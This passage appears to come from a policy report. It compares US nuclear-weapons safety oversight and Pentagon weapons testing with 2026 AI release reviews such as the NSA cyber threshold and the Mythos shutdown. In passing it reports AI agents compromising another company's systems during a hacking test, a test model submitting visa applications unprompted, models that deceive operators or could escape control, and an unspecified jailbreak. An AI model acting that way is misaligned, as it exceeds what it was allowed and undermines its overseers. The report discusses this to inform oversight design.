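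Walske set different limits for electrical faults that could set off a weapon in the normal way. The probability had to be at most one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in ordinary storage and handling, and at most one in a million in an accident. Neither one-in-a-million limit restricts how often accidents happen.

In 1972, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, worked out how to meet the electrical limit. They sealed the firing circuit behind two "strong links", switches that stay open unless they receive the right signal. One closes only with a code from the operator, and the other only with the motion of a real flight. They also added a "weak link", a part that fails early in a fire and leaves the weapon unable to detonate.

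Tests suggested that each strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both would fail in fewer than one accident in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But if an accident bad enough to defeat one strong link has a 1 in 100 chance of defeating the other, the combined risk could be as high as 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit.

The first weapon with this system entered service in 1977. By 1990 only 52% of the stockpile had it, and the rest did not meet the standard set in 1968. That year the House committee published the findings of an expert panel led by the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell. The panel was concerned that officials had failed to address serious problems for at least a decade after learning of them.

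The most worrying case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while waiting on runways, ready to take off. Experts had warned since 1974 that a fire or collision could scatter its plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. In September 1980, a bomber loaded with the missiles burned for about three hours at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. The Air Force kept the missiles on alert for another ten years and took them off only after the danger became public in 1990.

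The Drell panel traced such delays partly to priorities. During the Cold War, improvement programmes favoured powerful, light warheads and long range, and making old weapons safer competed for money with building new ones. A 1984 Pentagon directive asked for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which put the armed forces' needs first. Some safety features had military drawbacks. An explosive that rarely detonates in a fire has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the usual kind, which makes a warhead heavier. The electrical system, however, was fairly simple and cheap, so its slow adoption is harder to defend.

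The reviewers also had conflicts of interest. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the two groups that examined its safety, and most of their members reported to that service. A one-star admiral chaired a higher safety committee that had some two-star members, and the panel thought that challenging them could threaten the admiral's career. It recommended separate teams to look for faults that could report directly to the secretaries of defence and energy. It also wanted the burden of proof to be on those who said a weapon was safe. Under Rasser's proposal for an AI agency, the government would instead have to prove that a model was dangerous.

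The armed forces were just as slow to accept use-control locks, which keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, after members of Congress found some of those weapons on allied aircraft with very little American protection. Commanders of long-range bombers and missiles resisted for years because they feared a lost code would stop them from firing in a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that the code for some missiles was a row of zeros until 1977. The Air Force denies this.

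No accident has caused an American weapon to produce a nuclear explosion, and the panel praised the services' care in handling them, but luck also played a part. When a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps for detonation, and a Sandia engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster. Later in the 1990s, the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* judged that most of the panel's concerns had been resolved, largely because the government had retired the older weapons. The end of the race with the Soviet Union had made that possible.

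Engineers at the laboratories knew about the dangers, but only the armed forces could take a weapon off alert. An AI authority that relied on a security agency to test a model the agency itself favoured would similarly separate knowledge of the dangers from the power to act on them. The missiles came off the bombers once the laboratories' concerns reached Congress and the press, so a right to report directly to outsiders may help a safety tester as much as a seat on an internal committee.

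### The weapons plants

The factories that made plutonium, uranium parts and finished warheads never needed a licence from an outside regulator, even after 1974. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) argues that the government kept outsiders away during the Cold War to maximise production, and that workers, neighbours and the environment suffered serious harm.

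The plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, released roughly 700,000 curies of iodine-131, mostly in the 1940s. That is tens of thousands of times as much as escaped in the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Some of the releases were deliberate. In December 1949, three months after the Americans detected the first Soviet atomic test, Hanford released about 8,000 curies in one night to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium factories. People living nearby did not learn of this until 1986, when the Department of Energy gave in to public pressure and published thousands of pages of old records.

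Outsiders gained some power over the plants through ordinary environmental law. In 1984 a federal judge ruled that hazardous-waste law applied to a weapons plant in Tennessee, despite the department's claim that it could regulate itself. In June 1989 FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made the plutonium cores of warheads, to look for environmental crimes. The department stopped plutonium work there a few months later. Safety concerns had already led it to shut down Hanford's last production reactor in 1987 and the Savannah River reactors in South Carolina in 1988.

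Neglecting safety to produce more weapons eventually stopped production. The Drell panel noted that the shutdown at Rocky Flats had interrupted the manufacture of a new submarine warhead. A government that cares only about national advantage therefore has a reason to want careful oversight, at least in the long run. But officials under pressure to meet this year's target may have left their jobs by the time the plant closes. The Cold War was also ending by then, and the government probably would not have accepted such long shutdowns in 1955.

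Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988. Its five members are meant to be independent nuclear safety experts. They can send inspectors, investigate complaints and recommend changes, but they cannot license a plant, fine its operator or order it to stop. By law, they advise the energy secretary "as operator and regulator" of the plants (quoted in Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). The secretary can reject a recommendation but has to answer it publicly. In 2019, for example, the board recommended better protection for workers near the tritium facilities at Savannah River. The Energy Department rejected the recommendation, and the board could only ask for annual progress reports.

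This arrangement depends on the board's access to information and on the president's willingness to appoint members. By 2026, both were much reduced. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported that a retirement in January 2025 left the board with two members, one short of the three it needs to act formally. Since October 2025, Patricia Lee has been its only member. The Spokesman-Review explained that after a year without a quorum, the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations and could only advise informally.

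In April 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) complained to the energy secretary that his department was withdrawing access that the board's staff had held for years. In a March 10 memorandum, the department had claimed that the secretary could refuse access to anything he considered outside the board's jurisdiction. The board replied that the law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary, except where an individual lacks a security clearance or has no need for the information.

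The dispute has already stopped some safety work. The board's staff wanted to examine the electrical testers used on warheads at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles them. A faulty tester could send current into a nuclear explosive, the kind of danger Sandia's strong links guard against. In March the department paused its cooperation while it considered whether the board had the authority to conduct the review.

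In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that its problems with access were the worst in its history. The Department of Energy had explicitly refused eight of its requests in six months. One was for the technical reviews behind the department's decision to permanently exempt two Pantex facilities from basic nuclear safety requirements. The department said the reviews were only for internal use. In November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site where the Atomic Energy Commission once tested its bombs.

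Some department officials have argued that they need not answer certain requests while the board lacks a quorum, and they describe many of the withheld papers as drafts or as unrelated to nuclear facilities. Sosson, a senior department official, noted that the board typically receives more than 3,000 documents a year, but that total offers little reassurance if the missing ones concern the most dangerous work.

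The department is loosening its own rules while producing more warhead parts. In August it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked the department's inspector general to find out whether the changes weaken safety and how far contractors shaped them. The department says it is modernising its operations by judging contractors on results instead of procedures. *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026) reported that a fire in June was the fourth preventable one since 2023 in the sealed boxes where workers handle plutonium. The fires began before Project Velocity, so they show a weakness that predates the new rules.

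The board resembles an independent agency proposed for AI, which would test models and publish the results while someone else decides on release. The board worked fairly well for most of three decades, when the department cooperated. But an adviser that cannot stop work has little leverage once the operator stops sending it information. A law could make permission to operate depend on the tester's access to information, so that withholding a document would delay the project instead of the review. The fines in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would not help if the department, which would run the AI tests, wanted to hide something itself.

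### Why naval reactors have a better record

The US Navy's reactor programme is the strongest evidence that a military organisation can judge its own safety well. It designs, operates and regulates the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers without a licence, and the law also exempts it from the safety board's oversight. Since the 1950s, its ships' reactors have run for a combined total of more than 7,000 years without an accident that significantly harmed the public. Two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion*, sank in the 1960s, killing all 228 people aboard, but investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss.

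Much of the record comes from the programme itself, and secrecy limits what outsiders can check, but a serious release of radiation in a harbour would be hard to hide. In 1991 the GAO, which had criticised the weapons plants for years, examined the programme's land-based sites and found no significant deficiencies.

Admirers of the naval reactor programme often credit its success to giving one office authority over both safety and performance. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the programme for more than three decades and held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. He controlled the reactors' design and maintenance and the training of their crews. Since 1982 the director has normally served for eight years. A director who stays that long is more likely to be in charge when a hidden fault causes trouble than one who leaves after two. But the Atomic Energy Commission also combined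 production with safety, and its safety record in Nevada was poor, so putting both in one office is not enough to ensure safety.

Technical competence probably matters more than whether operators' own lives are at risk. Rickover personally interviewed officers who wanted to join the Navy's nuclear programme, and its engineers kept using the same basic type of reactor, so they could learn from each fault. Crews in the US Army's much smaller reactor programme had as much to lose as any submarine's, but in January 1961 one of its experimental reactors in Idaho, SL-1, exploded and killed its three operators. Someone had pulled a control rod too far out by hand, and SL-1's design, which was worse than that of the submarine reactors, let a single rod start a runaway reaction.

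The danger to crews is another explanation, and Rickover encouraged this view by going on the first sea trials of nearly every new nuclear submarine. Soviet experience suggests that danger to crews is not enough either. Soviet sailors also lived beside their reactors, yet eight men on the submarine K-19 died of radiation within weeks of a cooling failure in 1961, and a reactor explosion during refuelling killed ten people in 1985. The Soviet Union had hurried its first submarines into service to catch up with the Americans. Its sailors could not delay a launch, and the officials who could were on land, whereas Rickover could refuse a ship and was also on board for the trials.

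The Navy also had less to give up for safety than the weapons designers did. A submarine whose reactor fails cannot fight, and one bad accident would close foreign ports to American ships, so safety usually helped military performance. In a warhead the two often conflicted, because a safer explosive added weight and a lock might delay a launch.

Nobody can cleanly separate these causes with only one such programme to study, but the comparison suggests that an AI authority with close military ties would be stricter about faults that hurt the armed forces, such as a model that fails to follow orders, than about misuse by outsiders.

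## What happened when the armed forces judged whether their own weapons were ready?

The American armed forces have repeatedly bought weapons in large numbers before they finished testing them, even though they have good reason to be strict about faults. A rifle that jams, for example, endangers the soldier holding it.

A large American weapons programme traditionally has four approval points. At Milestone A, officials approve work on the technology the weapon needs. Milestone B starts full development, and Milestone C allows a limited first run, called low-rate production. Troops then try the weapon in conditions close to combat before officials decide on full-rate production. By law, the purchasing chief of the service that wants the weapon normally makes these decisions for programmes begun since October 2016.

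Concurrency means starting production before testing ends. Some overlap is normal because the final tests require weapons from the production line. Overlap can also bring a weapon into service years earlier. But if a test reveals a fault, the armed forces have to change the design and repair every copy they already own.

### A tester without a veto

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after a 91–5 Senate vote. A letter to the defence secretary published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) traces the decision to failures such as the M16 rifle, which jammed in combat in Vietnam. The president nominates and the Senate confirms the director, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The director reports to the defence secretary and Congress, not to the services that buy the weapons.

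The director can hold up the final tests of a major programme by refusing to approve the test plan. After the tests, the director must report on whether they were adequate and whether the weapon works. Officials may not approve full-rate production until Congress has that report, but they can then go ahead even if its findings are bad. The director can't stop low-rate production either. If the first run exceeds 10% of the planned total, the Pentagon must explain why to Congress but doesn't have to stop.

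A bad test report can still be enough to end a weapons program. The Army was already producing the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun, when it did poorly in tests that the new office watched in 1985. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion.

### Missile defence before the tests were done

On December 11, 2002, an interceptor meant to protect the United States from long-range missiles failed to separate from its booster rocket in a test. Six days later President George W. Bush announced that the first interceptors would go into service by 2004. The system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, is designed to destroy a warhead in space by crashing an interceptor into it. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* listed 44 interceptors in 2021, 40 in Alaska and four in California.

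Earlier in 2002, the defence secretary had let the Missile Defense Agency set its own procedures and milestones so that it could deploy new equipment as soon as the technology allowed, according to DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*. The first interceptors therefore went into service without the usual full-rate production decision, which the testing office could have delayed until it reported.

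The agency lowered the first interceptor into its silo in July 2004. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptors failed to launch.

| Period | Attempts to hit a target | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to December 2002 | 8 | 5 |
| December 2004 to July 2013 | 8 | 3 |
| June 2014 to December 2023 | 4 | 4 |

The agency then repeated the mistake with a new version of the part that hits the warhead, which it began deploying in 2008, before any successful intercept. Both tests in 2010 failed, and Malenic reported that the December test was a repeat of the January one. The new version did not hit a target until June 2014. The agency had expected to spend $236 million to show that it worked, but testing and repairs raised the cost to more than $1 billion.

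The system had been on duty for almost thirteen years when it first hit a target with the range of an intercontinental missile, in May 2017 (Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*).

Of the 20 attempts, 12 (60%) succeeded. If the armed forces fired four interceptors at each incoming missile and the failures were independent, at least one would hit about 97% of the time. But interceptors of the same design can share a fault, as the two failures in 2010 suggest. The tests were also easier than a real attack. Philip Coyle, who directed the testing office until 2001, called them "scripted for success", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

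By 2025, DOT&E judged that the system could defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, such as basic decoys. It still thought the agency often designed flight tests to demonstrate a new feature rather than to imitate an attack. In December 2024, the office had rejected the agency's test plan because the plan lacked the resources for future flight tests. Other testing continued, and the agency later received the money to replace an important test ship, which removed one of the office's main objections. So the office can sometimes get better tests, even for a system already in service.

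The case for early deployment was reasonable. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and an interceptor that works half the time is better than none, since a miss leaves the country no worse off unless its leaders took more risks because they trusted the interceptor. A neutral decider would also consider how rivals react, which intercept tests don't measure. To build the system, the United States withdrew in June 2002 from a treaty limiting missile defences, and Vladimir Putin cited American missile defences in 2018 when he presented new Russian nuclear weapons.

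### The F-35

The F-35, a stealth fighter for the Air Force, Navy, Marines and American allies, is the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programme. Development began in 2001 and production in 2006. In 2009 GAO compared the planned purchases with the flight-test schedule.

| Year | Aircraft bought so far | Total cost | Flight tests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 | $0.9 billion | Under 1% |
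| 2009 | 30 | $7.4 billion | 2% |
| 2011 | 132 | $28.2 billion | 34% |
| 2013 | 360 | $57.0 billion | 88% |
| 2014 | 506 | $72.3 billion | 100% |

Testing fell far behind this plan. In 2013 GAO found that about two-thirds of development testing remained. The Pentagon had cut its orders, but it still intended to buy 289 aircraft for $57.8 billion before flight testing ended. Under the 2009 plan, it would have bought 71 more aircraft for almost the same amount.

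In February 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of purchasing, called the early start of F-35 production "acquisition malpractice", according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 Production Was Acquisition Malpractice* (2012). He exaggerated when he said production had begun years before the first test flight, since a test aircraft first flew in December 2006. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Concurrency Was Acquisition Malpractice* reports that he blamed the early start on "optimistic predictions" that computer models were good enough for testing to reveal few problems.

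The direct cost of fixing early aircraft was fairly small. Drew reported the Pentagon's own estimate as $1.69 billion, about 3% of the $57.8 billion, with $1.19 billion for known faults and $500 million for faults it expected to find. The government paid for all the changes to the first four batches. In August 2011, Kendall told the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, to bear a reasonable share from the fifth batch on (Congressional Record (2011)). Until then, the company had little financial reason to want fewer aircraft built before the tests.

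The repair bill leaves out aircraft that are never fully repaired. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a group that investigates government waste, warned in *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans* that the services could be left with early aircraft that never reach the full standard.

A much larger cost came from a cooling problem. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) describes how Lockheed Martin discovered in 2008 that the aircraft needed more air from the engine to cool its electronics. The company asked for an engine change in 2013, but officials decided it was too late because the design was already finished and checked. The engines now wear out faster, which adds an estimated $38 billion to the programme's lifetime cost. A programme with hundreds of aircraft on order is hard to stop for a redesign, although concurrency did not cause the original misjudgment.

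The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024, a month after the testing office submitted its classified report. By then the programme had delivered more than 900 aircraft, over a third of the planned total, and factories had been working at or near the full rate for years, so refusing approval would have changed little.

The estimated cost of developing and buying the F-35 has risen from $233 billion in 2001 to $485 billion. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) names concurrency, the practice of producing aircraft before development and testing are finished, as one of the major causes. Part of the increase pays for upgrades that were not in the original plan. Early production also had benefits, such as allowing Israel to use its F-35s in combat in 2018, six years before the decision to begin full-rate production.

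The programme then had the same trouble with an upgrade to the aircraft's computers. In April 2024 the programme's head blamed delays on trying to develop, test and operate the jet all at once, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The military had refused to accept new aircraft until the upgrade worked, but later accepted them with interim software that at first allowed only basic training flights. In June 2026 those aircraft still could not fly in combat (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*).

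### Are these cases typical?

Optimistic estimates are common, though both of these programmes are famous for their problems and may make the Pentagon look worse than it is. In 2006 Mark Arena and colleagues at RAND examined dozens of completed American weapons programmes. On average, the final cost was 46% above the estimate at the start of full development, after adjusting for inflation and for changes in the number of weapons bought. If the errors had been random, overruns and savings would have roughly balanced.

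This can happen even when the people making the estimates are unbiased. Officials who choose among competing proposals partly on price will tend to pick those with underestimated costs, much as the most optimistic actor determines the outcome in the unilateralist's curse. A licensing authority that reviews every frontier model avoids this selection effect, unless developers can choose among several testers.

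The evidence against concurrency itself, the overlap between a weapon's development and its production, is weaker. In 2011 Don Birchler and colleagues compared this overlap across a range of programmes and found that it did not reliably predict cost growth. Programmes with little overlap sometimes did worse. Overlap adds little cost if the design is sound, so the damage may depend on how much officials know about a weapon when they start buying it.

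### When speed saved lives

Mine-resistant vehicles are the best argument for buying first and testing later. Roadside bombs killed hundreds of American troops a year in Iraq, many of them in flat-bottomed Humvees. A mine-resistant vehicle sits higher off the ground and has a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast to the sides. South Africa had used such vehicles since the 1970s.

Marine commanders in Iraq asked for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles in February 2005, but the Pentagon bought few until Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them its top purchasing priority in May 2007. The Pentagon then ordered from several manufacturers at once and tested the vehicles while the factories were building them. Thousands reached Iraq within about a year.

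Pentagon officials credited the mine-resistant vehicles with saving thousands of lives. But the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan found in 2012 that while replacing lightly armoured vehicles with moderately armoured ones had saved lives, moving up to the much more expensive mine-resistant ones had not measurably reduced deaths. Some of the new vehicles also rolled over on poor roads, killing soldiers. Still, almost nobody thinks the troops should have kept their old Humvees until engineers had finished every test.

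Each week's casualties showed the danger of waiting, and the danger of the new vehicle was limited. Suppose a six-month delay for extra testing would have led to 200 deaths, while skipping the tests carried a 20% chance of a fault that would kill 50 people before the Army withdrew the vehicle. Skipping the tests would then prevent 200 deaths and cause an expected 10. If the fault would kill 5 billion people instead, even a 1 in 100,000 chance of it would mean 50,000 expected deaths.

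The vehicle protected the same soldiers who were exposed to its faults, and the Army could repair or withdraw a bad model. The wait was long because the Marines' request stalled among officials who had other plans for the money, not because of testing. A faster purchasing system could therefore have saved lives without weaker tests.

### The cuts of 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's testing office. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office would go from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one leader.

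Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year, about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion defence budget the Pentagon later proposed for 2027.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's work but reduced its capacity to oversee tests. Some staff had to cover kinds of weapons they knew little about. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract ended.

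The letter from Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, gives more of GAO's figures. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the programmes the office oversees from 265 to 173. That is nearly six programmes per post, up from about two. The office also covers only 15 of roughly 110 programmes that use a faster purchasing route, and some of its staff fear that the services could choose this route to avoid realistic tests.

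Nobody has yet shown that the cuts let a faulty weapon reach troops. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* notes that GAO found only a greater risk, but a fault that testers miss may stay hidden until a war. Congress responded in its 2026 defence act by requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. According to the letter, the Pentagon is not meeting that requirement.

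On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That worry is plausible, since AI makes it easy to combine scattered facts. But POGO (2026) found the files still on the website on August 17, where a determined adversary could also have found them, and copies exist elsewhere. The removal mostly affects future reports, which voters and outside experts would otherwise use to check the Pentagon's claims.

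### The AI memorandum of January 2026

Hegseth also favored speed in AI. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued his AI strategy. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. A badly aligned model might deceive its operators or achieve its goal in a way they would have forbidden. Hegseth did not define the word, and he could have meant agreement between offices and plans, as officials also use it. The memorandum uses "aligned" and "aligns" that way elsewhere. The sentence would then mean that departments should not wait until everyone agrees. The technical meaning fits better in a strategy about AI models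 and their risks, but both readings are possible.

If he meant the technical sense, he was judging p and A without giving a figure for either. The claim could be true of a model that drafts supply orders and false of one that helps choose targets. A rule that speed always matters more has no approval threshold, because no level of risk would justify refusal.

The rest of the strategy backs the sentence with specific measures. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He also wanted contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model, which was the main demand in the later dispute with Anthropic.

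The board cannot waive the law on operational testing, but that law mainly covers major programmes. A programme generally counts as major if it will cost more than $525 million to develop or $3.065 billion to buy, in 2020 dollars. The Pentagon could subscribe to a powerful AI model for much less, so the price would not trigger the same tests even if the model had larger effects than a fighter jet.

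There is a good argument for faster tests. A two-year trial of an AI model would be useless, because the model would be obsolete before the trial ended. Software is also easier to replace than an aircraft, so troops can try a model, report its faults and get a new version within days. This works for faults that users notice and survive, as with the mine-resistant vehicles, but poorly for a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do serious harm. Trump's June memorandum did require testing and controllable models, so Hegseth's sentence is only part of American policy.

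### How close is a purchase to a licence?

The Pentagon's buyers are under more pressure to approve than an AI licensing authority would be, because refusing a weapon leaves the armed forces without it, while refusing an AI model's release does not stop the armed forces from having the model. But the buyers also have better incentives to be careful, since their own troops suffer when a weapon fails and their own budget pays for the repairs. Even so, they bought hundreds of aircraft on the evidence of computer models. An AI authority's mistakes would mostly harm people abroad, though its officials might take more care over a catastrophe that could kill them too.

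The timing of the F-35's approval is the most useful warning, because it came after 900 deliveries, when cancelling the aircraft no longer looked realistic. An AI developer might first run a model internally, then give it to government agencies and selected companies, and only later apply to release it to everyone. By then thousands of organisations might depend on it and refusal would look just as unrealistic, so officials would in effect have made the decision at an earlier stage, with less evidence.

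A limit on early use would help only if it were binding. If Congress had made its 10% threshold for low-rate production a strict limit, the Pentagon could have bought only about 247 of its planned 2,470 F-35s before the final tests. That would have kept the full-rate decision meaningful, but it would also have left pilots flying older aircraft for longer. The equivalent for AI would be a cap on the number of users, or on the kinds of work a model may do, until the authority finishes its review. The cap would also have to bar the developer from publishing the model's weights.

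## What have the American and Chinese release reviews shown so far?

The American government began to control the release of frontier models in the spring and summer of 2026, while China has reviewed public AI services since 2023. The American president first weakened a planned review to protect the country's lead over China. Within a month, his administration had forced two American models offline.

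### From 90 days to 30

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about it. Officials then drafted an executive order that invited developers to show new models to the government up to 90 days before release.

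Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony about three hours before it started. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a call that morning in which David Sacks reportedly told the president that the industry feared a voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead.

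This is the clearest known case of the race weakening an American review. The draft was already mild, since participation was voluntary and one clause ruled out licensing. But the lead may not have been Trump's only reason for cancelling the ceremony. Another person told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, he might have cancelled it even without a rival.

On June 2 Trump signed a new version, Executive Order 14409, which cut the review to 30 days at most. In the text the White House published, that period ends when a developer shares the model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

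There were also practical reasons for a shorter review. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have about six models to examine at once under a 90-day review, compared with two under a 30-day review. A 90-day review would also last as long as a three-month lead over China. A neutral decision-maker who thought that American releases displaced riskier Chinese ones might have shortened the review too.

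### Who chooses the models, and what they measure

The order gives the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. Agencies test models' hacking ability on a classified benchmark, and the director decides how high a score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director must consult other officials, including the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, but does not need their agreement.

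This threshold depends only on cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or one that deceived its operators, would fall below the threshold if it were poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes making models act on human values, towards security against outside threats such as cyberattacks.

The threshold probably still covers many models that could escape human control, because the most capable models tend to be good hackers and an escaping model would need to break into other computers. OpenAI's agents did something similar during a hacking test, when they compromised another company's systems in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. But an examiner who selects a model for its hacking skill may not check whether it deceives people.

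The order also lets officials see a model early without stating which findings would justify asking the developer to hold it back. Classifying the benchmark may be sensible, since a published one would show attackers what to train for, but as a result nobody outside the government can work out its approval threshold.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day in early December, and warned that humans could lose control of AI. The cyber threshold does not measure the risk of losing control.

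### Eighteen days offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a similarly powerful version for general use. Security researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent about it. Within about a day, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees.

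Hogue-Spears explains in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Anthropic switched off both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. Mythos 5 came back first, for approved American organisations. Fable 5 returned on June 30, after 18 days.

The legal basis was doubtful because Lutnick relied on export-control law, and the software never leaves the country when a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server. Rasser reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

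An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the shutdown was meant to keep the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. A neutral decider could accept such a delay. In the earlier example, where a release is worth 10 and a catastrophe is worth −10,000, halving a 0.1% risk is worth 5. Postponing the release by 18 days would reduce its value by much less than 5.

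But a neutral decision-maker would also want hospitals and banks abroad to have time to prepare, and would have no reason to treat an American criminal as less dangerous than a foreign one. The letter restricted only foreigners. Transformer argued that officials knew Anthropic would have to shut out everyone and used export law because they had no better tool.

The government may also have been punishing Anthropic, which it was already fighting over military uses of Claude. Rasser thought an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity. The two sides may also have misunderstood each other. In Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, one person familiar with the dispute said that an agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks might have made the export controls unnecessary. The White House and Anthropic began work on such a scale that month, according to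 RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

Whatever the motive, the shutdown is strong evidence against the simplest form of the argument about national bias. The administration took two of the country's best models off the market just after it had shortened a review to protect the American lead.

### Approvals that officially do not exist

On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners. It had planned a general release that day but held back at the government's request, which Sam Altman called "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved the general release, which followed the next day.

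The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, and one official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted". This is legally correct, because no statute required OpenAI to ask. But OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's models, which the Center for American Progress saw as an implicit threat to every future frontier model.

If officials deny making a decision, they don't have to publish reasons for it, and critics have nothing to challenge in court. The developer can't easily challenge it either, because officially it chose to wait. Altman called the process productive and expected it to improve.

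Officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews in early August but kept it secret. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic unanswered questions about it, such as which models it covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress warned that a president could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while denying the Democrats early access, but it offered no evidence that this had happened.

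In October, Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that on October 15 the members adopted a charter that gives them until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. They commissioned a report on three kinds of risk, one of which is "model control and accountability", and planned a system for developers to report incidents. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

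The task force therefore pays some attention to loss of control, which the cyber threshold doesn't cover. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, and reporting a danger doesn't stop a release.

Officials may also have blocked more models than the public knows about. On December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. VandeHei did not name the models or explain what was wrong with them.

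### Why a security agency might prefer refusal

A government can refuse a model's release and still use the model itself, so the formula for a national decider should compare approval with that internal use. The earlier formula compared approval with nothing happening.

Let G be the advantage the country gets from exclusive internal use, and let u be the probability that this use causes a catastrophe. G can be larger than A, the advantage from a public release, because rivals cannot use the model and may not know what to defend against. The country gains bB + A − psL if the authority approves the release, and G − usL if it refuses and the agencies use the model in secret. The authority approves when

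p < (bB + A − G)/(sL) + u

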